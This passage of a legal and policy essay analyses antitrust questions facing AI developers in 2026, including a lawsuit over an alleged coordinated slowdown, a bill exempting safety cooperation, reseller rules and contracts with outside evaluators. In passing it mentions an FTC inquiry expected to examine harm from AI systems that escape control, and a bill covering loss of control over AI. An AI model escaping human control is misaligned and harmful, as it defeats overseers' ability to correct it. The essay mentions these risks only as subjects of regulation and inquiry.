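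The order the plaintiffs want would still let each company slow down on its own. The plaintiffs also accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or for an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They object to competitors settling the matter privately. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quoted their argument that the law doesn't let competitors decide "that competition is too dangerous".

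The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. They cite no internal documents, minutes or confidential witnesses (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They allege that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. They also point to a July statement in which people at the leading companies acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

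Making an agreement in public doesn't make it lawful. If one petrol station owner announced that he would raise his prices if the station opposite did the same, and the other owner publicly answered "agreed", they would have a price-fixing agreement. The plaintiffs' difficulty is showing that the AI companies agreed on anything so definite. Altman said he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", but that statement leaves open how much Google should slow down, when it should start and what happens if a company cheats.

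Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver" of antitrust law for some safety conversations, and Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knowingly took a legal risk. The companies could reply that Amodei was describing coordination that hadn't begun, and that Altman meant only safety work that the law already allows.

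Lehane's talks may matter more than the essay because they were private discussions between competitors. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying Bloomberg, reported that the talks appeared to be about cooperation on safety, not a broader agreement to slow down. They would help the plaintiffs little if the companies compared methods for testing models, but would make the case much stronger if the companies discussed release dates.

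Damages would also be hard to calculate. A subscriber who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT would have to show how much better it would have been without the alleged agreement, and the plaintiffs sued only six days after they say the harm began. OpenAI had also paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, apparently for its own reasons, so not every delay could be due to an agreement. The request for a court order avoids part of this problem because it concerns future harm.

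On 21 September, Arab48 reported that no court had ruled on the allegations. A decision on whether such a case can go ahead usually takes months, because defendants first get time to respond and ask the judge to dismiss it. News reports of the suit do not mention any claim about resellers or about evaluators' contracts.

The companies' commitments on evaluators carry less legal risk than a joint slowdown. Anthropic promised to embed evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI then promised to do the same. Competitors often match each other's promises, and customers lose nothing if two companies let in more inspectors. But if the companies agreed on the terms they would offer, such as a veto over publication, evaluators could no longer seek better terms from one than from the other. Reuters reported that both companies sought control over publication in the October negotiations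 but didn't allege that they had agreed with each other to seek it.

### Does safety cooperation need a waiver?

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives some antitrust protection to companies that do research together. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, and members that notify the government generally face single rather than triple damages if they lose. The Act therefore reduces what members stand to lose in a lawsuit, but it does not guarantee that their cooperation is lawful.

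The Act might help if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set up a joint project to build software that detects distillation. It would do little for an engineer who discovers an attack and wants to call her counterpart at another company immediately, because fast-moving research often doesn't suit formal contracts, according to Just Security. It would also offer little protection to an agreement to slow AI development, because such an agreement would limit what members research outside the joint venture, and the Act mostly excludes agreements that do this.

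Officials have been sceptical about an antitrust exemption. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for one and compared them to "moat digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and offered to meet any leading developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, also thought legitimate safety work needed no exemption.

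These officials largely support Altman's view, at least for conversations about tests, incidents and attacks. They are much less reassuring to companies that want to slow down together. Yet Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that in October some AI companies were still approaching Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

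The risk of private lawsuits is the best argument for a new law. The Justice Department can promise not to sue, but subscribers still can, as the Buist plaintiffs did. Official guidance may persuade a judge, but it doesn't bind the court. Company lawyers may therefore forbid conversations that are probably legal, because a mistake could cost far more than the conversation is worth to any one company.

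The antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. One wanted prompt replies, since they can take months. The same expert warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures. The Chamber, a business lobby group, didn't name the experts, so readers can't check who their clients are.

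Coordinated limits on access could raise the hardest legal questions. Anthropic first released its Mythos model only to selected partners, partly because of the danger of misuse. Just Security pointed out that this kind of limited release might also delay distillation, but only if other developers with comparable models did the same, because distillers would otherwise copy whichever model was easiest to reach. Each developer can lawfully limit access on its own, but if they agreed to hold back their models together, a court might treat the agreement as a restriction on output and find it illegal per se.

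### What the Schiff–Banks bill would allow

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July to address this problem. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information and help one another to reduce certain serious risks, including biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and distillation by China or another listed country that significantly threatens national security. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the release, training or use of AI if they first notified the Justice Department.

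The companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did served other purposes. This test could be hard to meet for distillation, because a developer that stops a rival from copying its model protects its sales as well as national security. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase the overall risk.

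Contributors to Just Security who had helped to shape the proposal argued that these conditions would make abuse highly unlikely. Their article paid little attention to the requirement that the government keep the companies' notices confidential. This is a weakness because, if three developers agreed to delay a model, their customers might never learn of the agreement.

The exemption for sharing information wouldn't permit "boycotting", so it wouldn't protect an agreement to refuse everyone on a shared blacklist. Developers might try the bill's other exemption, because an agreement to keep a model from certain resellers arguably limits its "use". They would then have to notify the Justice Department and tie the ban to a listed risk. A ban on a network of fake accounts working for a Chinese developer might qualify, but a ban on an Irish router that had merely failed to get OpenAI's approval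 wouldn't.

Congress may not pass the bill in this form. Asianet Newsable, relaying Bloomberg, reported that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. By early November the House had passed its version, but the Senate hadn't begun its floor debate, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers planned investigations of AI companies. The bill's sponsors come from both parties, so they could introduce it again.

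### The charge of a cartel

Critics of Amodei's plan think it would protect the companies proposing it. An article in The American Conservative argued that slower development would let Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI spend less on training without fear that another company would overtake them. It also argued that regulation would burden new companies more than rich ones, and that coordination with China could weaken the cheap Chinese models that compete with Claude and GPT.

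Developers could save a lot by delaying together. Suppose three developers each spend $10 billion on a new model, mainly because the other two are doing so. If they all wait a year, each keeps its $10 billion for that year, none falls behind the others, and their subscribers keep paying the same price for an older model. The companies would benefit even if all three chief executives sincerely feared for human safety, so evidence of their sincerity wouldn't answer the charge.

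Members of a cartel are tempted to cheat. According to the article, the American railways solved this problem by getting the government to publish their prices, so that none could secretly undercut the others. Evaluators who work inside several AI companies could similarly check whether each was keeping to an agreed pace. METR now works at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has already estimated how much Anthropic's research has sped up.

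But any agreement to slow down for safety would need the same checks, because a careful developer wouldn't wait if it suspected that its rivals were racing ahead. So the presence of inspections doesn't show whether an agreement is a cartel or a safety measure. Better evidence would be what the companies agreed to limit and when the limit ended. A rule that a model must pass a particular test before release lets the fastest developer go ahead once its model passes, while a rule that nobody may release a better model until next summer also protects the slower companies.

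Amodei's defenders can point out that he asked for government involvement, whereas a cartel usually tries to avoid attention. This only partly answers Ferguson, who worries that the government would help the companies keep others out. A better reply is that the proposed rules would exempt smaller developers. Under a framework that Anthropic published in June, the rules would apply only to developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

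The thresholds would protect a small company until it became a serious competitor. A company that reached them would have to pay for tests, reports and outside evaluators while it was still trying to catch up with Anthropic. It could probably afford this with a research budget of $1 billion, but the cost would take a larger share of its budget than of Anthropic's. A limit on computing power would hurt it more than inspections would, because it might need more computing power than the leaders to close the gap.

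A private slowdown also wouldn't bind developers who didn't join it. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all waited a year, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up, and customers could switch to them through a router. Unlike a successful cartel, the three companies would then risk losing business to protect the public. They would risk less if they could also restrict routers, prevent distillation and persuade governments to slow everyone else down. The developers are pursuing versions of all three, though each also has a plausible safety reason.

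## Do the parallel restrictions amount to coordination?

OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate openly against distillation, but neither has announced any agreement about resellers or evaluators' contracts. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have alleged one in a lawsuit, an official inquiry or an academic article. The Buist suit is about the pace of development. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs place most of the alleged coordination on 12 September. That was almost four weeks before Anthropic announced its new rules for intermediaries.

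The lack of an allegation proves little, since the rules took effect only in November and companies that collude try to hide it. But without one, a case would have to start from the two companies' visible conduct, which was to tighten similar restrictions at about the same time.

### When courts infer an agreement

Competitors often behave alike without agreeing to. If two ferry companies serve the same island and one raises its fare, the other may follow because it expects to keep its passengers anyway. American lawyers call this conscious parallelism. It is lawful, even though passengers pay more, because each company decided for itself.

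In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred an agreement among eight film distributors. The manager of two Texas cinema chains had sent them all the same letter, which named all eight as recipients. He wanted them to bar later-run cinemas from showing their major films for less than 25 cents or as part of a double bill. The distributors largely complied. The government had no proof that they had spoken to one another, but each knew that the others had received the same demand. Each risked losing business if it complied alone and could expect higher profits if they all did. The new terms also broke sharply with past practice.

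Fifteen years later, in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount*, a cinema in suburban Baltimore complained that every major distributor had refused to give it new films. The jury sided with the distributors, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand. Downtown cinemas drew much bigger audiences, so each distributor had a good reason to refuse regardless of what the others did.

Lower courts have since developed lists of "plus factors", the further evidence they look for when competitors behave alike, though the lists vary from court to court. Courts ask whether the companies had a motive to agree, whether each acted against its own interest unless the others did the same, whether they had opportunities to exchange information, whether their behaviour changed abruptly, and whether it has another explanation. In a market with few sellers, having a motive and seeming to act against self-interest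 may show only that the sellers watch one another, as a federal appeals court explained in *In re Flat Glass Antitrust Litigation* (2004).

Plaintiffs have to show more as a case proceeds. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone subscribers alleged that the regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and that this one fell short because each company might have chosen to stay out on its own. To reach trial, plaintiffs must meet the standard in *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), in which American television makers accused Japanese rivals of conspiring for two decades to sell at a loss. That standard requires evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently. The less economic sense the alleged conspiracy makes, the more persuasive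 the evidence has to be.

The European Union's test for parallel conduct is also strict. In its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the Court of Justice considered producers who announced similar prices each quarter at nearly the same time. Customers wanted early notice to plan their costs, and they told producers what competitors were charging, so price information spread quickly without any secret contact. The Court ruled that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if concertation is the only plausible explanation.

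European law is tougher on companies that receive information and keep quiet. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message that it would cap their online discounts at 3 percent. The EU Court of Justice held that an agency which knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded, unless it publicly distanced itself, reported the plan to the authorities or produced other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving bigger discounts. Sending the message wasn't enough by itself to prove that an agency had read it.

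### Agreements through a middleman

Competitors can also coordinate through a company that deals with all of them, which lawyers call a hub-and-spoke arrangement. The company is the hub, and its separate agreements with the competitors are the spokes. Under US law, the competitors have conspired with one another only if an agreement among them, called the rim, connects the spokes.

In the 1990s, for example, Toys "R" Us wanted toy makers, including Mattel and Hasbro, to limit what they sold to warehouse clubs, which undercut its prices. The toy makers valued the clubs as customers, and none wanted to limit sales to them unless the others did too. Toys "R" Us passed assurances between them that the others would go along. In 2000 an appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the manufacturers had agreed with one another as well as with the retailer.

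Several organisations could play this part for AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum connects them directly, and cloud platforms and large routers sell models from competing developers. Suppose a large router asked OpenAI and Anthropic to refuse to supply its smaller competitors and told each that the other was willing. If both then refused to supply them because of that assurance, their arrangement would be much like the toy makers'. No public evidence suggests that this has happened.

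OpenAI's new duties for approved intermediaries could produce a similar effect with no agreement between developers. A router's customer usually has one account for every model. If OpenAI reports a customer for distillation and the router closes the account, the customer loses access to Claude too, and Anthropic loses a sale because of OpenAI's decision. But there is no rim unless Anthropic knew about the arrangement and took part on the understanding that its own reports would have the same effect.

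### The reseller rules

| Plus factor | Evidence for an agreement | Evidence for separate decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Routers let customers switch easily between GPT and Claude, so both companies might gain from having fewer of them | Distillation and shared subscriptions hurt each company whatever the other does |
| Acts against self-interest | A router that OpenAI refuses can send its customers to Claude | OpenAI can approve the routers it wants to keep; Anthropic's ban covers customers who were often avoiding its prices |
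| Opportunity and information exchange | Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, where OpenAI shared its findings on the July campaign | The known exchanges concern attacks, not terms for resellers |
| Abrupt change | The companies announced their changes 13 days apart, and OpenAI's approval rule is new | Anthropic had been tightening access in steps for more than two years |
| Other explanations | Misuse doesn't explain every clause, such as OpenAI's ban on training substitutes | The companies faced the same distillers and responded with different rules |

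The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 6 June 2024, available in the company's archive, already prohibited customers from giving access to people in unsupported locations and from training models on Claude's outputs without permission. By September 2025 the policy also covered people who reached Claude through authorised resellers, according to ConductAtlas (2026). The October ban on unauthorised proxies therefore extended an approach that Anthropic had adopted long before OpenAI announced its approval rule.

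In September 2025, Anthropic also gave up sales without waiting for its rivals when it excluded companies under Chinese ownership. An executive put the effect on revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Nicholas Cook, a lawyer specialising in AI, called it the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company and said people would ask whether others should follow, according to International Business Times' *US AI Giant Anthropic Bars Chinese-owned Entities*. Thirteen months later, OpenAI revised its usage policies without adding an ownership test.

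That episode makes it harder to treat a company's sacrifice as a sign of agreement with its competitors. Anthropic gave several reasons for the exclusion at the time, including that the excluded companies could distil its models. If Anthropic was willing to accept that loss alone, it probably didn't need a promise from OpenAI before shutting down proxies that resell cheap subscriptions.

The differences between the rules also weigh against an agreement. An honest router that pays full price must apply to OpenAI but has no clear duty to apply to Anthropic. That would be a strange gap to leave if the two companies had wanted to weaken routers together, because a router that OpenAI refused could keep its customers by moving them to Claude. Companies can agree on an aim and pursue it by different means, or vary the wording to avoid suspicion, but a plaintiff would need evidence of that, because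 different rules aren't parallel conduct in the ordinary sense.

The shared channel is the most useful fact for a plaintiff. By Infobae's account, OpenAI shared its findings on the July campaign through the Forum, and Anthropic announced its changes eight days after OpenAI made the campaign public. If OpenAI had also told Forum members that it planned to require routers to apply for approval, and Anthropic had taken the plan into account, Article 101 might apply even without a promise from Anthropic. OpenAI has described sharing only its findings about the attack, which carries much less legal risk.

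Government pressure could also lead several developers to adopt similar restrictions. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reports that the White House asked OpenAI in June 2026 to limit a new model to government-approved users, though that request concerned the model's release, not resale.

### How much can 13 days prove?

The two announcements came 13 days apart, according to EconoTimes' dates. If each company changed its policies four times a year, at random and independently, OpenAI would make an average of 4 × 26/365 = 0.285 changes in the 26-day window that extends 13 days on either side of Anthropic's announcement. The chance of at least one OpenAI change that close to Anthropic's would then be 1 − *e*^−0.285, or about 25 percent.

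Judging by the companies' own records, four revisions a year seems too many. OpenAI's changelog has 14 dated entries since February 2021. Excluding the October 2026 entry, whose timing is in question, leaves 13, of which only three date from 2024 or later. Anthropic revised its usage policy less often. It made only one revision between the June 2024 version and the one announced in October 2026, and announced it in its *Usage Policy Update* of 15 August 2025.

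The answer also depends on what counts as a change. The tracking service ConductAtlas (2026) began monitoring OpenAI's policy on 11 May 2026 and logged four changes by 26 July. None altered the rules; one, for example, removed a list of languages from the top of the page.

| What counts as a change | Changes per year | Chance of one within 13 days either side |
|---|---|---|
| The assumed rate | 4 | 25% |
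| OpenAI's changelog, February 2021 to early October 2026 | 2.3 | 15% |
| OpenAI's changelog, January 2024 to early October 2026 | 1.1 | 7.5% |
| Anthropic's usage policy, June 2024 to early October 2026 | 0.9 | 6% |
| Every edit to OpenAI's policy that the tracker logged, May to July 2026 | 19 | 75% |

The coincidence looks less likely when the rate comes from counts of substantive changes than it did under the assumed rate. But the counts include very few events, and each period starts on the date of a change, which raises the estimated rate. Leaving out Anthropic's June 2024 version would halve the 6 percent figure to 3 percent. Including other documents would raise the figures, since OpenAI also changes its service terms, most recently on 13 November.

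Even a figure of 6 or 7 percent would be only the chance of two dates falling this close together if the companies acted independently and nothing else linked the dates, not the probability that they acted independently. Several things might have linked the dates. US agencies published their warning about distillation on 8 September, and OpenAI's disclosure followed three weeks later. Both companies may also tend to revise their policies in the autumn. OpenAI's entries include 25 October 2022 and 29 October 2025, and Anthropic's previous revision took effect in September 2025.

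Anthropic's October revision covered much more than access. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* (2026) reported that it reorganised the rules on deception, elections, weapons and surveillance, and dropped a blanket ban on personalised voter targeting. Such an overhaul would probably take months to prepare, and a company would be unlikely to schedule all of it around a few lines on proxies.

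The dates also attract attention because they turned out to be close. Anthropic has at least four large American rivals: OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. If each revises its policy as often as OpenAI has since 2024, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one will do so within 13 days of Anthropic.

As a made-up example, suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the companies agreed, and that companies with an agreement would announce within 13 days of each other half the time. If independent companies would do so 7.5 percent of the time, the dates should raise her estimate to about 26 percent. If independent companies would do so 30 percent of the time because they share the distillation problem, her estimate should rise only to about 8 percent.

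On the public evidence, the reseller rules look like separate decisions. A plaintiff could show that the companies had the opportunity to coordinate and acted at roughly the same time, but the rules differ, each company had its own reasons, and Anthropic had been moving toward such restrictions for years. A court applying *Twombly* would probably dismiss a complaint that alleged only opportunity and similar timing.

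### The evaluator terms

| Plus factor | Evidence for an agreement | Evidence for separate decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | If neither offers evaluators more freedom, neither has to match the other's offer | Each has trade secrets to protect and prefers to avoid embarrassing reports |
| Acts against self-interest | Strict control undermined promises both had made in September and might drive good evaluators to a rival | Control over publication benefits a developer even if its rival has none |
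| Opportunity and information exchange | OpenAI said it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety; METR dealt with both OpenAI and Anthropic | No report says that the companies discussed evaluators' contracts |
| Abrupt change | Weeks after praising independence in public, both were seeking strict control in private | Developers had used consent clauses before |
| Other explanations | The companies made similar demands at the same moment, before any public standard required them | Technology companies commonly restrict what outsiders may publish, and the two companies' terms soon diverged |

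The restrictions on evaluators are more alike than those on resellers. Reuters reported that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. They were negotiating privately with some of the same organisations, and each stood to gain if the other held firm, because evaluators could not then get better terms from either.

The September promises show that the companies competed on this. Altman replied to Amodei's essay the day it appeared, saying that embedding evaluators was "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Altman accepted a proposal to let evaluators in, so a plaintiff might call the exchange an invitation and an acceptance, like the letter in *Interstate Circuit*. But he promised nothing about keeping control of their reports, and OpenAI's later statement on editorial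 independence suggested that it would not control them.

That exchange also explains why both companies were negotiating at once. In mid-September both publicly committed to embedding evaluators, and on 29 September both signed the White House accord, which called for independent evaluation without specifying how it should work. Both therefore had to write new contracts in early October. They had used confidentiality clauses before, and a company lawyer drafting a contract in a hurry would probably start from the old one. On this reading, the demands for control were a return to past practice after the companies had departed from it by promising independence.

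Later events fit separate decisions better than coordination. By mid-October Anthropic had given up its veto over METR's embedded team, and OpenAI's November pilots came with different terms. These changes don't rule out a secret agreement, since a member might break one under public pressure, but an agreement that lasted only until the first press report would have been of little use to its members.

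The evaluators are unlikely to have acted as a hub, because they opposed the developers' demands, whereas Toys "R" Us and the Texas cinema manager wanted the restrictions they asked for. METR could have told each company what the other was offering, but it would have had good reason to mention the more generous offer. Some information may still have passed between the companies through evaluators, for instance if an evaluator asked OpenAI for a clause that Anthropic had already accepted.

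The evaluators, unlike the developers, openly adopted a common position, in their September letter, and several of the organisations behind it compete for the same contracts. Agreements on terms between competing suppliers can also raise antitrust questions. But the signatories didn't promise to turn down work that fell short of the letter's terms, and METR has since accepted broader redactions than they asked for. If the evaluators' public list of demands isn't an unlawful agreement, similar demands from developers aren't obviously one either.

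The evidence on evaluators is more suggestive of coordination than the evidence on resellers, but is still not enough to show it. Two companies wanted the same thing at the same time, and each had enough reason to want it independently. Showing an agreement would take evidence of a message between them, or of an assurance passed on by someone who dealt with both.

### One exclusive contract or several?

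Reuters attributed the proposed ban on working inside two developers at once to one source and didn't report which company had raised it. There may have been no parallel conduct on this point.

If OpenAI were the only developer to apply such a ban to whole organisations, the ban would resemble an ordinary conflict-of-interest clause. A law firm that represents one side in a merger can't represent the other, and clients accept this because they can hire someone else. METR could choose between OpenAI's terms and Anthropic's more flexible ones. Much of the harm would fall on OpenAI, because a good evaluator might pick Anthropic.

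Exclusive contracts have a different effect if every developer adopts them. Suppose six organisations can do this work and three developers each sign two of them exclusively. Each developer still has evaluators, but an evaluator that quarrels with its only client loses all its income and access. A fourth developer that wanted outside evaluators would find none available.

Exclusive contracts are more attractive to a developer if its rivals use them too, because it then risks losing fewer evaluators to those rivals. That gives the developers a motive to agree, just as the Texas cinema manager's letter gave the film distributors one. An agreement to divide the evaluators among themselves would look much like dividing up a market, which US courts treat as illegal per se.

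Even without an agreement between developers, a court could review each developer's contracts with evaluators, because those contracts are themselves agreements. In *Delimitis v. Henninger Bräu* (1991), a case about pubs that had to buy their beer from one brewery, the European Court of Justice held that judges should consider the combined effect of similar contracts across the market. A brewery's contracts could break the law if all the similar contracts together kept competitors out and that brewery's contracts contributed significantly to this effect. Developers with many exclusive evaluators could face the same test in Europe.

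### Documents that would decide the matter

The evidence that would settle whether the companies agreed is mostly private:

- **Dated drafts of the two usage policies**, with the memos that proposed them. If OpenAI drafted its approval rule before it knew anything of Anthropic's plans, the closeness in time would mean nothing. A memo from September that described Anthropic's unpublished changes would be very hard to explain innocently.
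- **The Frontier Model Forum's agendas, minutes and messages from July to October 2026.** These would show whether members discussed only attacks or also what they planned to do about routers. Records of who opened each message would matter in Europe after *Eturas*.
- **Messages between the companies' policy and legal staff**, including any from the safety talks that OpenAI described in September.
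- **The draft contracts that each developer sent to evaluators.** Both might contain standard confidentiality wording from the same law firm's template. An unusual clause that appeared in both during the same week would be more telling, especially if it repeated a drafting mistake.
- **Evaluators' notes of the negotiations.** A remark such as "the other company is asking for this too" could be a bluff, public knowledge or a sign of contact, so an investigator would have to ask how the speaker knew.
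- **Decisions on routers' applications and closed accounts.** If routers that OpenAI refused soon lost Claude as well, without breaking any of Anthropic's rules, that would suggest more than similar policies.

Even a damaging email may not prove coordination. A T-Mobile executive had written that a rise in text message prices was collusive, but a federal appeals court ruled for the phone companies in 2015, partly because there was no evidence that he had ever communicated with the other carriers. The most valuable documents would come from people who took part in the decisions or in contacts between the companies.

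Private plaintiffs usually can't demand such documents until their complaint survives a motion to dismiss, and under *Twombly* the complaint may need some of them to survive. If the Buist suit survives such a motion, it could uncover a few, since Amodei proposed both coordinated limits and embedded evaluators in the same essay. Government investigators can demand documents before filing a case. METR and other evaluators that negotiated with both developers may already have both sets of draft contracts, though confidentiality clauses could prevent them from publishing a comparison.

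## What do governments require on access and outside evaluation?

Governments require very little of developers on resale. A router that loses access to GPT or Claude usually has no legal right to regain it, even if the developer cut it off for purely commercial reasons. In June 2026 the US government restricted access instead, cutting off most customers of new models. Lawmakers have done more about outside evaluation, though most of their rules still let the developer pick the evaluator.

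### Can a router make a developer sell?

The *Colgate* decision, which lets American companies choose their customers, has an exception for a company trying to create or keep a monopoly. The Supreme Court has applied the exception narrowly.

In *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985), a company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen ended a joint ticket it had long offered with the owner of the fourth. It then refused to sell its rival any lift tickets, even at full price. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company, partly because it had given up sales to hurt a competitor.

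In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a New York law firm complained that Verizon had given poor service to rival phone companies that used its network. The Court ruled that antitrust law gave the firm no claim, and described *Aspen* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. It reasoned that forcing companies to share what they built would reduce investment and leave judges setting prices and terms. It also worried that making rivals negotiate with each other could help them collude.

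A router that had bought GPT at list price for years could compare itself to the owner of the fourth mountain in *Aspen Skiing*. OpenAI would answer that it couldn't tell who was behind the router's requests, which is an ordinary business reason for refusing. The router would also have to prove that OpenAI had monopoly power. That would be difficult because Claude and Gemini are available and customers have recently moved a lot of spending between Anthropic and OpenAI.

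The closest American ruling on APIs also favours developers. The FTC sued Facebook in 2020, partly for denying API access to apps that competed with it. In June 2021 a federal judge held that a general policy of refusing competitors was lawful even for a monopolist. OpenAI could use that reasoning to defend its decision to stop supplying Cursor after SpaceXAI bought it.

A developer takes a greater antitrust risk by attaching conditions to access than by refusing it. In *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), an Ohio newspaper turned away advertisers who also bought time on a local radio station, and the Supreme Court found that it had tried to monopolise the market. OpenAI would be doing something similar if it approved routers only when they dropped Claude, though a court would still consider how much market power OpenAI had.

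### Where European law might help

Article 102 of the EU treaty bans abuse of a dominant position, and dominance is easier to prove than monopoly under American law. But the traditional test for a refusal to supply is strict. In *Bronner* (1998), a newspaper refused to let a smaller Austrian rival use its home-delivery network. The Court of Justice said the refusal would be an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the smaller newspaper, had no objective justification, and concerned a service with no actual or potential substitute.

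The court relaxed the last requirement in February 2025. Google had refused to let an Italian energy company's app for finding car chargers work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps in cars. The court held that the refusal could be illegal even if the app could survive without Android Auto, because Google had built the platform for other companies' apps. Google could still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security.

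A router could argue that OpenAI likewise built its API for other companies' software. OpenAI would reply that it still allows applications to use the API, that it only wants to check businesses that pass on raw access, and that unidentified users are a security problem. OpenAI probably has the stronger argument, as long as it approves routers that can identify their users.

German law protects smaller businesses that depend on a supplier and have no adequate alternative, even if the supplier isn't dominant. In 1975 Germany's highest civil court accepted that a sports shop could depend on Rossignol skis, because customers expected a good ski shop to stock them. A German model-routing service could argue the same about GPT. It might still lose, because a supplier can refuse even a dependent customer if it has a good reason.

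As of early December 2026, no competition authority appears to have announced an inquiry into how developers treat routers. The European Commission has taken up a similar question in a case where AI developers are the ones denied access. In December 2025 it opened a case against Meta for barring general-purpose AI chatbots from the interface that businesses use to reach people on WhatsApp, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban. A decision against Meta would only partly help routers, because Meta's dominance in messaging is much easier to show than any developer's dominance in AI models.

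### What the FTC is investigating

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry began in the summer and concerned risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The agency gave no further details. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reported, citing a person with knowledge of the inquiry, that the FTC would examine whether the companies had broken the laws against unfair and deceptive practices, and would probably look at harm from AI systems that escape control.

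The FTC also enforces competition law, but nothing it has confirmed suggests that this inquiry covers resale. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, contrasted it with the agency's 2024 competition study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and of Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. In the study's January 2025 report, FTC staff warned that such partnerships could make it more expensive for the AI developers to switch to another cloud company, and could give the cloud companies sensitive information. The study covered the developers' largest partners and did not examine their terms for routers.

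Two weeks after confirming the inquiry, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. It planned to send demands to other organisations later, according to an Axios report cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. These may include the evaluator METR, which the agency also expected to examine, according to Reuters, cited in NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*.

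An FTC demand could require METR to hand over evidence that developers removed from its public reports, because a confidentiality clause in a private contract generally doesn't excuse anyone from a lawful government demand. The FTC normally has to keep what it collects this way confidential, so the public still wouldn't see the evidence, but the agency could check whether the redactions had hidden something important. Developers might also become more careful about what they show METR.

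### The June restrictions

The White House began to influence access before it had a formal procedure. In the spring of 2026, it asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, according to a Wall Street Journal report discussed in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, noted that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no thresholds for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request.

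In early June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order called participation voluntary. Later that month, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department directed the company to block foreign nationals from using either model. The National quoted the directive as covering "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside".

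Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. AI companies don't normally know their users' nationality, so Anthropic probably had no quick way to exclude only foreigners. Routers and internal gateways often hide users' names from Anthropic, which would have made this even harder.

On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the Trump administration's request, it would limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. There were about 20 at first, and OpenAI didn't name them. Hours later Anthropic said it could again offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had pitched as the safer of the two, stayed offline. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported both announcements.

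On that day, the two rivals restricted access to their newest models within hours of each other. The same officials were negotiating with both companies, which is enough to explain this without an agreement between them. This is a useful comparison for their October announcements, which came 13 days apart, although no one has reported that the government asked for those changes.

Both companies cooperated, but OpenAI said this kind of government process shouldn't "become the long-term default" and called the limits a short step towards wider release. Anthropic said it was pleased with the partial release and would keep working to make Fable available again.

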